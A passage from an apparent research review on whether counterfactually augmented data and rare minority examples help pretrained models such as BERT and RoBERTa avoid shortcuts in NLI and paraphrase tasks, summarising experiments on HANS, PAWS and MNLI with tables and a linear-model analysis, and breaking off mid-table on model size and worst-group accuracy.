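However, the deletion removed 6.4 per cent of MNLI, which is about 25,000 pairs, or some 35 times the 727. In most of them, the hypothesis shared many but not all of its words with the premise. The near-chance scores therefore came from models trained with very little evidence of any kind against the shortcut, and they don't show that the 727 pairs alone had taught the models to resist it.

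The number of useful examples may be even lower than 727. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, presumably because they matched words more strictly. In 133 of these, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by learning a rule about negation and still ignore word order everywhere else.

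Results for the separate parts of HANS also fit the explanation. About 85 per cent of the 727 pairs are of the lexical overlap type, and that is where both base models did best:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.5 | 70.0 | 63.9 |

RoBERTa gained 11 to 13 points over BERT on every type. Because BERT made fewer errors on lexical overlap, this gain removed about half of its errors there, but only about a quarter on the other two types. The similar point gains therefore don't necessarily count against a special role for the minority examples.

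### Why PAWS needs more examples

Tu and colleagues also found minority examples in QQP, in the form of 247 pairs of questions with identical words and different meanings. To find out why these helped so little, they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. All the models soon reached 100 per cent on HANS, but on PAWS they improved slowly and struggled to reach 90 per cent even with the full set.

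PAWS sentences are harder to analyse than HANS sentences. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. Their parse trees, which show how phrases nest inside one another, have an average height of 11.4, compared with 7.5. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were less accurate on PAWS when the sentences were longer and their parse trees taller.

HANS is also unusually repetitive, with only thirty templates, so a model can learn the templates instead of the general rule. McCoy and colleagues saw signs of this when they added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but withheld some types. BERT handled some of the withheld types, such as sentences that open with an adverb. But it scored 0 per cent on passives that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added pairs included many passives that do not entail it. Fast learning on HANS is therefore a poor guide to how many minority examples a model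 needs in varied text.

For PAWS, models need thousands of examples that break the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP, BERT-base rose from 33.5 to 85.0 per cent on the challenge set while staying at 90.5 on QQP, and it was still improving as the last pairs were added. DIIN, a network with only 590,000 parameters and no pretraining beyond its word vectors, rose from 32.8 to 83.8. Pretraining therefore gave little advantage with either amount of data, since neither model could do the task with 247 minority examples and the two were almost level with 12,000 more. A classifier that ignores most word order gained only 1 point from the same data, so the extra examples helped only models that can represent differences in word order.

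Other work points to the same two conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence depends on how easily a model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence there is for it in the fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found that adding counterexamples helps less when the robust feature is hard to extract. When counterexamples made up about 1 per cent of the data or less, models tended to drop one shortcut and adopt another. By comparison, the 247 pairs in QQP make up about 0.07 per cent of that dataset.

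Premise 2 therefore looks false for QQP, at least for models of this size. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their 12,000 pairs with 12,000 additional ordinary ones, but ordinary pairs seem unlikely to have done as well, since the models had already trained on hundreds of thousands of them. A bigger concern is that the same procedure produced both the PAWS training pairs and the test pairs. In a partial check, a DIIN model trained with the Quora pairs also improved on PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia, though less than one trained on Wikipedia pairs.

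### Why fine-tuning has to last longer

Developers often fine-tune a model like BERT for three or four epochs, because accuracy on ordinary test data stops rising around then. McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base model scored 53.8 per cent on HANS. Tu and colleagues' model, which was the same size, scored 62.5 per cent, and they attribute the difference to longer fine-tuning. In their runs, accuracy on MNLI levelled off around the third epoch, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

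To see why, they followed the neutral and contradiction pairs in which at least 80 per cent of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. The training loss, a measure of error, took more than 15 epochs to approach zero on these pairs, much longer than on the data as a whole. This is probably partly because such pairs are rare. In batches of 32, one of the 727 complete-overlap pairs appears about once every 17 batches, and most of the other updates either reinforce the shortcut or are unrelated to it.

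*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) reproduces the delay in a much simpler setting. One feature predicts the label correctly except in a fraction ν of cases, and a second feature allows perfect prediction. Accuracy tends to stay for a while at 1 − ν, the score available from the first, spurious feature alone, even though a linear model can solve the problem and training has no false optimum to get stuck in.

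A researcher comparing models who stops training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off may conclude that a model can't learn from minority examples when it just hasn't trained long enough. The effect still appears with newer software. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs to match earlier work, but reports that training for more than ten significantly improved HANS accuracy in every setting tested.

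### Training on related tasks

Tu and colleagues proposed multi-task learning for cases where minority examples are scarce. They trained one network on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. With QQP as the main task, adding MNLI, SNLI and HANS raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1 to 45.9 per cent for BERT-base and from 42.6 to 51.7 per cent for RoBERTa-base. With MNLI as the main task, BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5 to 68.2 per cent, but neither size of RoBERTa improved.

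Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa was already learning what it could from the minority examples in MNLI. On PAWS, where it had much more left to learn, RoBERTa gained nearly as much as BERT. So a stronger model may not need extra help with one pattern but may still benefit from help with another.

A second deletion experiment, with BERT-base, suggests that the other datasets mainly helped the model learn from the exceptions in QQP, rather than from the minority examples they contained themselves. Deleting 228 complete-overlap, non-paraphrase pairs from QQP cut accuracy on PAWS from 45.9 to 38.2 per cent, erasing most of the gain from multi-task learning. Deleting 228 random QQP pairs cut it only to 44.3 per cent, as did deleting the 727 minority examples from MNLI.

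This experiment is a cleaner test of the explanation than the one on MNLI because it removed only pairs that fully contradict the shortcut, about 0.06 per cent of QQP. But it used only one model, so it can't show whether a larger model would depend on those pairs more or less.

### Finding minority examples without naming the shortcut

Researchers normally have to know what the shortcut is before they can delete or add minority examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using "forgettable" training examples, which a model classifies correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, or never classifies correctly. A weak model is good at finding minority examples because it relies heavily on shortcuts and so keeps misclassifying the examples where they don't work.

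The weakest model, which ignores word order, identified 63,390 forgettable pairs in MNLI, about 16 per cent of the data. In MNLI as a whole, entailment pairs share more words than other pairs do, but among the forgettable pairs they share fewer. Words like "not" are three times as common in contradictions as in other MNLI pairs, but among the forgettable pairs they are slightly less common in contradictions. The method found exceptions to both shortcuts without anyone specifying either one, though many forgettable pairs may just be difficult or mislabelled.

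Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-base twice, first on all of MNLI and then on the forgettable pairs alone. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9 to 70.5 per cent, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.1. A second round on the same number of random pairs reached only 63.6 on HANS. They repeated the procedure on QQP with larger models, including XLNet:

| Model | PAWS, one round | PAWS, two rounds | QQP, one round | QQP, two rounds |
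|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.5 | 48.8 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| BERT-large | 36.0 | 54.4 | 91.2 | 88.3 |
| XLNet-base | 37.1 | 55.2 | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| XLNet-large | 48.4 | 65.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 |

The second round used no new data, yet every model gained 14 to 18 points on PAWS. The large versions gained about as much as the base versions, so after ordinary fine-tuning they still had about as much to learn from examples they had already seen. This is a problem for the argument against CAD, because larger models may generalise better from minority examples and still benefit from seeing more of them, or seeing the same ones more often.

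Part of the gain may have come from the models answering "no" more readily. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT could already separate entailments from other pairs in HANS fairly well, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. The second round brought the best threshold back to the usual 0.5. A similar shift would raise scores on PAWS, where most correct answers are "no", and lower them slightly on QQP.

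Forgettable examples work only as a supplement to other training data. BERT-base scored 49.6 per cent on MNLI when trained only on its own 17,748 forgettable pairs, compared with 74.7 per cent when trained on the same number of random pairs. The two-round method also did not improve results on several other diagnostic sets, including Adversarial NLI, which people wrote specifically to fool models.

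### Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

The models in Tu and colleagues' study are small by current standards. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two models more than 20 times the size of BERT-large, using just 1,000 MNLI pairs. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, so their MNLI scores of 92 to 93 per cent aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On HANS the results were:

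| Model | All pairs | Entailment | Not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

Both models still followed the shortcut on more than half of the pairs where it fails, but they had very little evidence against it. If the 1,000 pairs were typical of MNLI, only about two were complete-overlap minority examples. BERT-base did worse on HANS with all 727 such examples. This suggests that larger models need fewer exceptions, although the two studies differ in too many ways to say how many fewer.

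Gao and colleagues also tried putting the missing information into words, by adding a training objective built from two written instructions. The first was to use the full meaning of both sentences, and the second was to go by the words they shared. Training rewarded correct answers under the first instruction and penalised them under the second. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs rose, but only to 47.5 per cent for Llama and 50.3 per cent for Qwen.

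In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) ran an experiment on Llama 2 7B that is related to the deletion test. They fine-tuned the model on varying amounts of MNLI and then on pairs written by another copy of Llama 2. In one condition, they selected these pairs so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy then fell towards zero on the non-entailment lexical overlap pairs in HANS. Model-written pairs chosen at random did not consistently lower this accuracy.

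This is a harsher test than deleting the exceptions, because the model was trained on up to 73,000 added pairs that all fit the shortcut. The result shows that even a model with 7 billion parameters can learn a shortcut when its latest training data contain no exceptions to it. The test leaves open what the model would have done if the exceptions had merely been missing.

### When there are no minority examples at all

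Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from minority examples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. The first claim is well supported, and *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides further evidence for it, along with an exception to the second.

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa models on artificial tasks that a model could solve with either a grammatical rule or a surface rule. In one task, the label depended on whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but in the training sentences, the word "the" appeared in exactly those cases. The test sentences had one feature without the other, which showed which rule the model had learned. The researchers repeated this for 20 pairs of rules. They also tried replacing 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with examples that fit only the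 grammatical rule.

The number of minority examples needed fell as pretraining increased:

| Words of pretraining text | Minority examples needed to favour the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (the released RoBERTa-base) | sometimes none |

In separate tests, most of the models could detect the grammatical features even after little pretraining, but they lacked a preference for using them. Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so the trend may partly reflect parameter count.

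The last row is the exception, because RoBERTa-base usually chose the grammatical rule over the surface rule, the presence of "the", without having seen any counterexamples. It still preferred the surface rule in many of the other tasks, especially when that rule concerned capital letters. So pretraining can sometimes determine which rule a model learns when the fine-tuning data fit both. It mostly failed to do so in Tu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because entailment draws on grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world together, and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer such complex features.

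Current models have had far more pretraining. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on HANS rose with size among Llama 3.1 models of 8 to 405 billion parameters that were given only a few examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on minority examples can't explain that improvement, so the limit on extrapolation that Tu and colleagues observed in 2020 may not hold at that scale.

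For models that need to see exceptions, the case for CAD depends on which exceptions the ordinary data lack. MNLI already had enough high-overlap exceptions for RoBERTa to make some progress on HANS. QQP had too few for BERT to do well on PAWS, and adding thousands of edited pairs improved its results greatly. But Zhang and colleagues knew which shortcut they were targeting. CAD editors don't know the shortcut, so CAD would help in the same way only if they happened to write enough of the missing kind of example.

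## BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same counterfactual data

Joshi and He ran the experiment that led to the case against CAD for stronger models. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the counterfactual SNLI pairs from the original CAD project and, separately, on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested all four models on MNLI. The table gives the average accuracy (%) and standard deviation over five runs.

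| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 59.74 ± 0.29 | 73.77 ± 1.16 |
| CAD | 60.18 ± 1.05 | 70.05 ± 1.15 |

BERT gained 0.4 points, which is less than the spread between its CAD runs and so amounts to no difference. RoBERTa lost 3.7 points, about three times the spread in either set of runs. Joshi and He had expected something like this, based on Tu and colleagues' finding about minority examples. They concluded that current CAD may not cover many more robust features than a strong model can already learn from SNLI.

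This is weak evidence for a claim about scale, because it compares only two models, which differ in pretraining but not in parameter count, and the training set is small. The size of RoBERTa's loss is also odd, since its two scores should have been about equal if it had already learned everything the edits could teach. The loss means that replacing ordinary pairs with edited ones removed something useful from the training data.

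### The same comparison in other hands

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, came close to repeating the test while evaluating a new training method. Their baselines include plain CAD and an equal number of ordinary pairs, for four pretrained models. Besides the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, they used T5-base, a Google model that generates text, and SBERT, here a compressed relative of BERT tuned for comparing sentences. These are the averages over the two halves of MNLI, from seven runs:

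| Model | Ordinary pairs | CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 54.9 | 57.3 | +2.4 |
| BERT | 58.4 | 59.7 | +1.3 |
| T5 | 63.9 | 70.9 | +7.0 |
| RoBERTa | 70.8 | 70.6 | −0.2 |

Except for T5, the better a model is at the task, the less it benefits from CAD. T5 departs sharply from this pattern, but its result is hard to interpret because Google included labelled MNLI pairs in the pretraining mixture of the standard T5 release. MNLI was therefore hardly new to the model, and CAD may have preserved an ability that ordinary SNLI training disturbed.

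In sentiment tests on four other sources of text, counterfactual data raised scores by 1.1 points for SBERT, 0.9 for BERT, 0.5 for RoBERTa and 0.1 for T5. The higher a model scored after ordinary training, the less it gained. This trend fits the argument against CAD, although scores on some sources varied by more than 2 points between runs.

RoBERTa's 3.7-point loss did not recur in the other two studies. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) even reports that CAD generally beat the same amount of ordinary data, with a Bi-LSTM on NLI as the only exception. The three groups got similar MNLI scores for RoBERTa after CAD, at 70.0, 70.6 and 71.0 per cent. Their results differed more after ordinary training, where Joshi and He got 73.8, Qiu and colleagues got 70.8, and Fan and colleagues got a score below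 71.

The choice of ordinary pairs may explain part of this. In an appendix, Joshi and He redrew their training samples for a related experiment. On a test covering all kinds of edit, training on their original sample of ordinary pairs had given 67.8 per cent, while five new samples averaged 64.9. A lucky draw of that size would account for most of RoBERTa's apparent loss. Huang and colleagues, who drew five samples from the start, found no gain and no clear loss from counterfactual data on MNLI. The safer reading is that counterfactual and ordinary pairs worked about equally well for RoBERTa, and that counterfactual pairs were slightly better for BERT.

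### Complete and incomplete edits in a linear model

Joshi and He's linear model shows how training on edited data could work less well than training on ordinary data. As before, y is the label, the robust part xᵣ of the input has mean yμᵣ, and the spurious part xₛ has mean yμₛ. Here all variances are 1, and μᵣ and μₛ are unit vectors. The prediction is a weighted sum wᵀx, and E[·] is an average over the data.

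Least squares picks the weights that solve E[xxᵀ]w = E[xy]. If μ is μᵣ and μₛ stacked together, then E[xy] = μ and E[xxᵀ] = I + μμᵀ, which gives

w = μ / (1 + |μ|²) = μ/3.

This predictor relies on the spurious part as much as on the robust part. If xₛ were hidden, least squares would find the robust predictor, which has weights μᵣ/2 on xᵣ and zero on xₛ. Complete edits recover exactly those weights because they cancel the correlations of the spurious part.

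Now suppose the editors change only some of the robust features, xₑ, and leave the others, xᵤ, unedited. Let a = |μₑ|², so |μᵤ|² = 1 − a. In the pizza example, xₑ would be the verb and xᵤ the number of children. Least squares drops xᵤ along with xₛ and keeps only xₑ, with weights μₑ/(1 + a).

Joshi and He compare the predictors by averaging the squared difference between each one's output and the robust predictor's, on test data where xₛ is unrelated to the label. Let R = μᵣᵀxᵣ, P = μₑᵀxₑ and S = μₛᵀxₛ.

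- Without augmentation, the difference is R/2 − (R + S)/3, or R/6 − S/3. Since E[R²] = 2, E[S²] = 1 and E[RS] = 0, the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.
- With incomplete edits, the difference is R/2 − P/(1 + a). Since E[P²] = a(1 + a) and E[RP] = 2a, the error is 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = 1/2 − a/(1 + a).

The error with incomplete edits exceeds 1/6 when a is less than 1/2. So augmentation hurts if the edited features carry less than half of the squared length of μᵣ.

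Joshi and He give a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because their appendix leaves out part of one term. They set E[RP] to a(1 + a), which omits the product of the edited and unedited features, which contributes a(1 − a). The two groups of features are independent given the label, but both vary with it, so they are correlated across the dataset. They do include this correlation when they calculate E[R²]. Restoring the missing term lowers the threshold from 77 per cent to 50 per cent, which makes the model more favourable to CAD than the paper suggests.

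Fan and colleagues give formulas that confirm the lower figure. They use Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, and measure the angle between each classifier's weights and the robust classifier's. With unit variances, the cosine of that angle is 1/√(1 + |μₛ|²/|μᵣ|²) for ordinary data and 1/√(1 + |μᵤ|²/|μₑ|²) for CAD. When μᵣ and μₛ have length one, CAD gives the closer match if (1 − a)/a is below 1, which again means a is above 1/2.

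The threshold falls as the shortcut gets stronger. If |μₛ|² is s instead of 1, then in both calculations the threshold is a = 1/(1 + s). When s = 4, edits that cover a fifth of the robust signal are enough. They have to cover four fifths when s = 0.25, because removing a weak shortcut helps too little to make up for losing much of the signal.

That suggests why CAD might work less well for a stronger model. If pretraining has already reduced a model's reliance on shortcuts, the edits have less to correct, but neglecting unedited features still hurts performance. This is only an analogy, because s is a property of the data in the theoretical model and does not describe anything measured in RoBERTa.

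### Six kinds of edit

Real text has no vector of robust features to split in two. Joshi and He instead sorted the edits into perturbation types with a set of grammatical rules, and asked whether a model trained on one type could handle the others. These are their counts for the NLI collection, including the original of each edited example:

| Type | What the editor changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
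| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase, keeping the sentence structure | 2,760 |
| Lexical | Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech | 1,568 |
| Insert | Only adds words | 1,462 |
| Delete | Only removes words | 562 |
| Quantifier | Changes a number or quantity | 344 |
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation | 200 |

The three most common types make up 84 per cent of the total. For each, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edits, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Each column below is a test set made from one type. The first number in a cell is accuracy with the original sample of training data, and the second, from the appendix, is the average over five samples.

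| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 71.4 | 76.8 / 73.8 | 74.4 / 69.1 | 69.3 / 66.8 | 65.8 / 63.6 |
| Lexical | 79.7 / 81.8 | 68.6 / 74.0 | 71.5 / 74.9 | 69.9 / 72.4 | 66.0 / 68.8 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| Insert | 67.8 / 71.1 | 79.3 / 79.0 | 70.5 / 71.7 | 66.3 / 68.2 | 55.0 / 57.8 | 69.8 / 68.8 |
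| Resemantic | 77.1 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 76.6 | 75.3 / 75.4 | 71.3 / 70.8 | 66.8 / 67.3 | 70.2 / 70.4 |

With the original sample, a model trained on one type of edit did worse than the baseline trained on ordinary pairs in 11 of the 15 comparisons on an unseen type. Joshi and He took this as a sign that edits to one robust feature can stop a model learning others. They write that most of the trends hold after resampling, and models trained on lexical or insertion edits do keep their advantage on the matching type. But averaged over five samples, CAD falls below the baseline in only 4 of the 15 comparisons, all with models trained on insertions. Models trained on lexical or resemantic edits beat the baseline on every type.

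The harm predicted by the linear model is clear only for insertions. Training on them cut accuracy on negation edits by 9 points even after resampling, though that test has only 80 examples. Training on a narrow set of other edits helped less with unseen types than with the types in the set, which is a milder problem.

The harm is also smaller when edits make up a small part of the data. Joshi and He trained on 7,000 SNLI pairs, a tenth of them edits of a single type. All three versions beat the ordinary baseline by 1.5 to 2 points on the combined test, and none fell more than 1.5 points below it on any one type. Presumably, the models kept using the unedited features because most of their training data was ordinary pairs.

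A similar experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that Khashabi and colleagues had edited. It replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits of one type. Accuracy on edit types not seen in training rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, often by a lot. For example, RoBERTa trained with lexical edits scored 70.8 per cent on quantifier edits, against 61.0 for the baseline. But all of these test questions are edited too, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the editors' style.

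### More types against more pairs

Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions, and tested on unedited text. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types. With all six types, RoBERTa did better when trained on CAD than on ordinary pairs.

Two studies outside NLI had similar findings. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) found that models performed better with diverse edits, or with edits that act directly on the concept to be detected. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied sexism and hate speech detection, where edits aimed only at the core of the concept can lead a model to ignore context. Adding other kinds of edits reduced the problem.

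Adding more pairs of the same kind helped much less. On MNLI, RoBERTa's advantage from CAD disappeared at around 2,000 training examples, after which ordinary pairs were better. When the model was trained on BoolQ and tested on MultiRC questions, CAD and ordinary data performed equally well at around 1,000 examples, and more CAD beyond that made the model worse. Joshi and He suspect that it had overfitted to a few perturbation types. A new edit often repeats a change that editors have already made many times, whereas every new ordinary pair may add a robust feature that the training set lacked.

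### Stronger links with negation and word overlap

Editors can add shortcuts as well as remove them. They can easily turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", or write an entailed sentence by reusing the premise's words. Joshi and He found that hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were labelled contradiction more often in CAD than in ordinary SNLI pairs. Pairs where the premise contained more than 90 per cent of the hypothesis words were also labelled entailment more often in CAD.

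They then tested models on pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. On the negation stress test that Huang and colleagues had also used, accuracy was 57.5 per cent after ordinary training and 49.6 per cent after CAD. On naturally occurring pairs of this kind from MNLI, it was 63.3 and 55.7 per cent respectively. The evidence for the word-overlap result came only from label counts, because both models scored below 10 per cent on HANS.

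Qiu and colleagues' baselines reproduce the negation problem in three of four models. CAD lowered accuracy on the negation test from 41.0 to 35.4 per cent for BERT, from 45.2 to 35.1 for SBERT and from 52.5 to 45.8 for RoBERTa, but raised it by 4 points for T5. RoBERTa's better pretraining gave it a higher initial score, but its accuracy still fell. This counts against treating CAD as merely redundant for a strong model, since redundant data would not have changed the score.

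### Poor edits or strong pretraining

Joshi and He give two reasons for the RoBERTa result: the narrow range of the edits and the model's ability to learn from ordinary data. The learning curves show that pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The same RoBERTa gained from CAD at 1,400 examples but stopped gaining when both training sets grew. Its pretraining was fixed throughout, so the change must come from the content of the additional pairs.

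The narrow coverage of the edits can't fully explain the results either, because BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same edits and any difference between them must have another source. RoBERTa must have learned more from the ordinary pairs, or lost more without them. Coverage helps explain why CAD stops improving performance, and pretraining helps explain why ordinary data overtakes it sooner in one model than another.

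If the range of edits limits the gains from counterfactual data, a better collection could help RoBERTa as much as BERT, but if RoBERTa can find nearly all the robust features in ordinary pairs, even an ideal collection would add little. A researcher could test these explanations by widening the range of edits while keeping the number of pairs fixed, then comparing the two models' gains. Joshi and He widened the range for RoBERTa but did not do the same for BERT.

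Qiu and colleagues ran a partial version with T5, increasing the number of edits per original from one to four. Accuracy on the matched half of MNLI rose from 65.2 to 71.0 per cent. They credit the diversity of the edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs. They also report that the full CAD set outperformed 20,000 ordinary pairs by an average of 3.3 points across five tests. Nearly all of that margin comes from one stress test for word overlap, where CAD led by 14 points. On the two halves of MNLI, it led by 1.5 and 0.2 points.

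The best evidence that editors pick out robust features comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who replaced words in the training text with random ones. If the edited words carry the robust signal, randomising them should lower accuracy most on text from other sources, while randomising the other words should lower it less there or even raise it. An SVM trained on film reviews showed this pattern. Randomising the edited words lowered its accuracy by 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 on Yelp. Randomising the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp.

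BERT's results matched the prediction less closely. It lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were randomised, but it still lost 13.6 when the other words were. The smaller loss is consistent with Joshi and He's complaint, because it suggests the unedited text held robust features that BERT could use and the SVM, which only counts words, could not. Random words also garble the sentences a pretrained model relies on, so part of the loss may be unrelated to features. Longformer, a pretrained model for long documents, gained 3.9 points on Yelp in a similar test, where people had highlighted the deciding words instead of editing them.

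In NLI, randomising the words people had marked as decisive lowered BERT's accuracy on the two halves of MNLI by 22 and 25 points, compared with about 5 points for the unmarked words. Kaushik and colleagues point out that this comparison is uneven, because they had selected pairs with at least ten marked words, so randomising those words usually destroyed more of the text.

They also tested whether reversing the label is enough by itself. Four style-transfer programs, designed to change a text's tone and keep its content, rewrote film reviews with the opposite sentiment. BERT trained on the originals and these rewrites scored between 61.8 and 78.4 per cent on Amazon reviews. It scored 80.0 with the same number of ordinary reviews and 83.3 with human edits. The advantage of CAD therefore depends on good edits. Joshi and He do not dispute this, and they describe the two analyses as compatible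 because the words editors change are useful, but too few kinds of them appear in the data. Kaushik and colleagues left pretrained models' "surprisingly low susceptibility" to spurious associations for later work.

### Training that uses more than the edited words

If CAD makes models neglect unedited features, a different training procedure might make better use of the same edits. Qiu and colleagues attribute this neglect to cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. Suppose a classifier adds wᵣxᵣ and w_c x_c, where the edit reverses the sign of xᵣ and leaves x_c alone. Increasing wᵣ reduces the loss on both the original and its edited copy, while changing w_c reduces the loss on one and increases it on the other. Training therefore puts most of the weight on the edited feature.

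Their remedy adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. The method keeps each original and its edits in the same batch, so the model must separate the original from its edits and from unrelated examples with different labels. The unrelated examples differ from the original in many ways, which encourages the model to use features beyond the edited one. The total loss is λL_CL + (1 − λ)L_CE, where L_CL is the contrastive loss, L_CE is cross-entropy and λ sets the balance. Leaving neutral pairs out of the contrastive loss improved BERT's average on the five outside tests from 53.9 to 55.6 per cent. *SALAD* (2025), a later contrastive method, likewise generates only edits between entailment and contradiction.

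Fan and colleagues found what they call "myopia", the neglect of unedited features, in RoBERTa's errors on short film reviews. RoBERTa trained on ordinary reviews gave a 99 per cent probability that a review beginning "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style" was positive. After CAD it leaned slightly towards negative, apparently because it reacted to "predictable" and missed the contrast introduced by "but". Minimal edits tend to replace words and leave sentence structure intact.

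The ECF method adds two penalties. The first treats originals and edited copies as separate environments and favours features that predict the label equally well in both, so the originals can preserve features that the edits would discard. The second penalises differences between the representations of an original and its edited copy, but only in the parts that do not affect the prediction.

The table shows how many points each method added to plain CAD's score on text from other sources. It omits T5 because several of T5's printed sentiment scores are identical to RoBERTa's to the second decimal.

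| Method and data | Bi-LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, NLI (MNLI only) | not tested | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Contrastive loss, sentiment | not tested | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ECF, NLI | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| ECF, sentiment, human edits | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| ECF, sentiment, automatic edits, set 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| ECF, sentiment, automatic edits, set 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The gains grow from BERT to RoBERTa in four of the six rows, so they do not shrink as pretraining improves. RoBERTa evidently still had room to improve after plain CAD, and both methods recovered something that ordinary fine-tuning on the edits had missed.

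RoBERTa's two largest gains, though, mostly recovered accuracy it had lost to automatic edits. For these comparisons, Fan and colleagues used two sets of edits that programs had made by substituting words. Trained only on the original reviews, RoBERTa averaged 90.3 per cent on the three outside sources. Adding the automatic edits reduced this to 81.6 with one set and 83.8 with the other, and ECF then raised it to 87.5 and 88.8, still below the original average. BERT lost 4.2 points with one set of automatic edits and gained 1.4 with the other. Here the stronger model lost more accuracy from poor edits, as the linear analogy would suggest.

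A better training loss can also improve results on ordinary data, so a fair comparison uses one both with and without CAD. One of Qiu and colleagues' baselines applies a contrastive loss to ordinary pairs and to paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back. On MNLI, their method with CAD beat this baseline by 3.7 points for SBERT and 3.2 for BERT, but by only 0.5 for RoBERTa, which is within the variation between runs.

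## Model size and accuracy on the rarest groups

Joshi and He's comparison of BERT with RoBERTa left open the effect of parameter count. Two studies varied it directly, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models did worse on rare kinds of examples. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models did no worse on them and sometimes did better.

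Both studies divide the data into groups, one for each combination of a label and a spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, and worst-group error is 100 per cent minus that figure. One of the datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually gives the answer away:

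| Bird | Background | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | land | 3,498 |
| Landbird | water | 184 |
| Waterbird | water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird | land | 56 |

A model that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of these images and wrong on every waterbird on land. In MNLI, the spurious feature is a negation word in the hypothesis. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports 14,671 training pairs with this feature. Of these, 11,158 are contradictions and 1,521 are entailments, which makes entailment with negation the rarest group.

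### Giving rare groups more weight

Sagawa and colleagues divided the loss on each training example by its group's share of the data. Every group then carries the same total weight, so one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land.

For Waterbirds, they passed every image through a single pretrained network and kept its output fixed. They combined that output at random into between 1 and 10,000 new features and trained a simple classifier on them, so more features meant more parameters. They also trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the rarest group is blond men. The third dataset was simulated.

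The table compares models too small to classify every training example correctly with overparameterised models, which have more than enough capacity to do so. The figures are worst-group error in per cent.

| Data and training | Best small model | Overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
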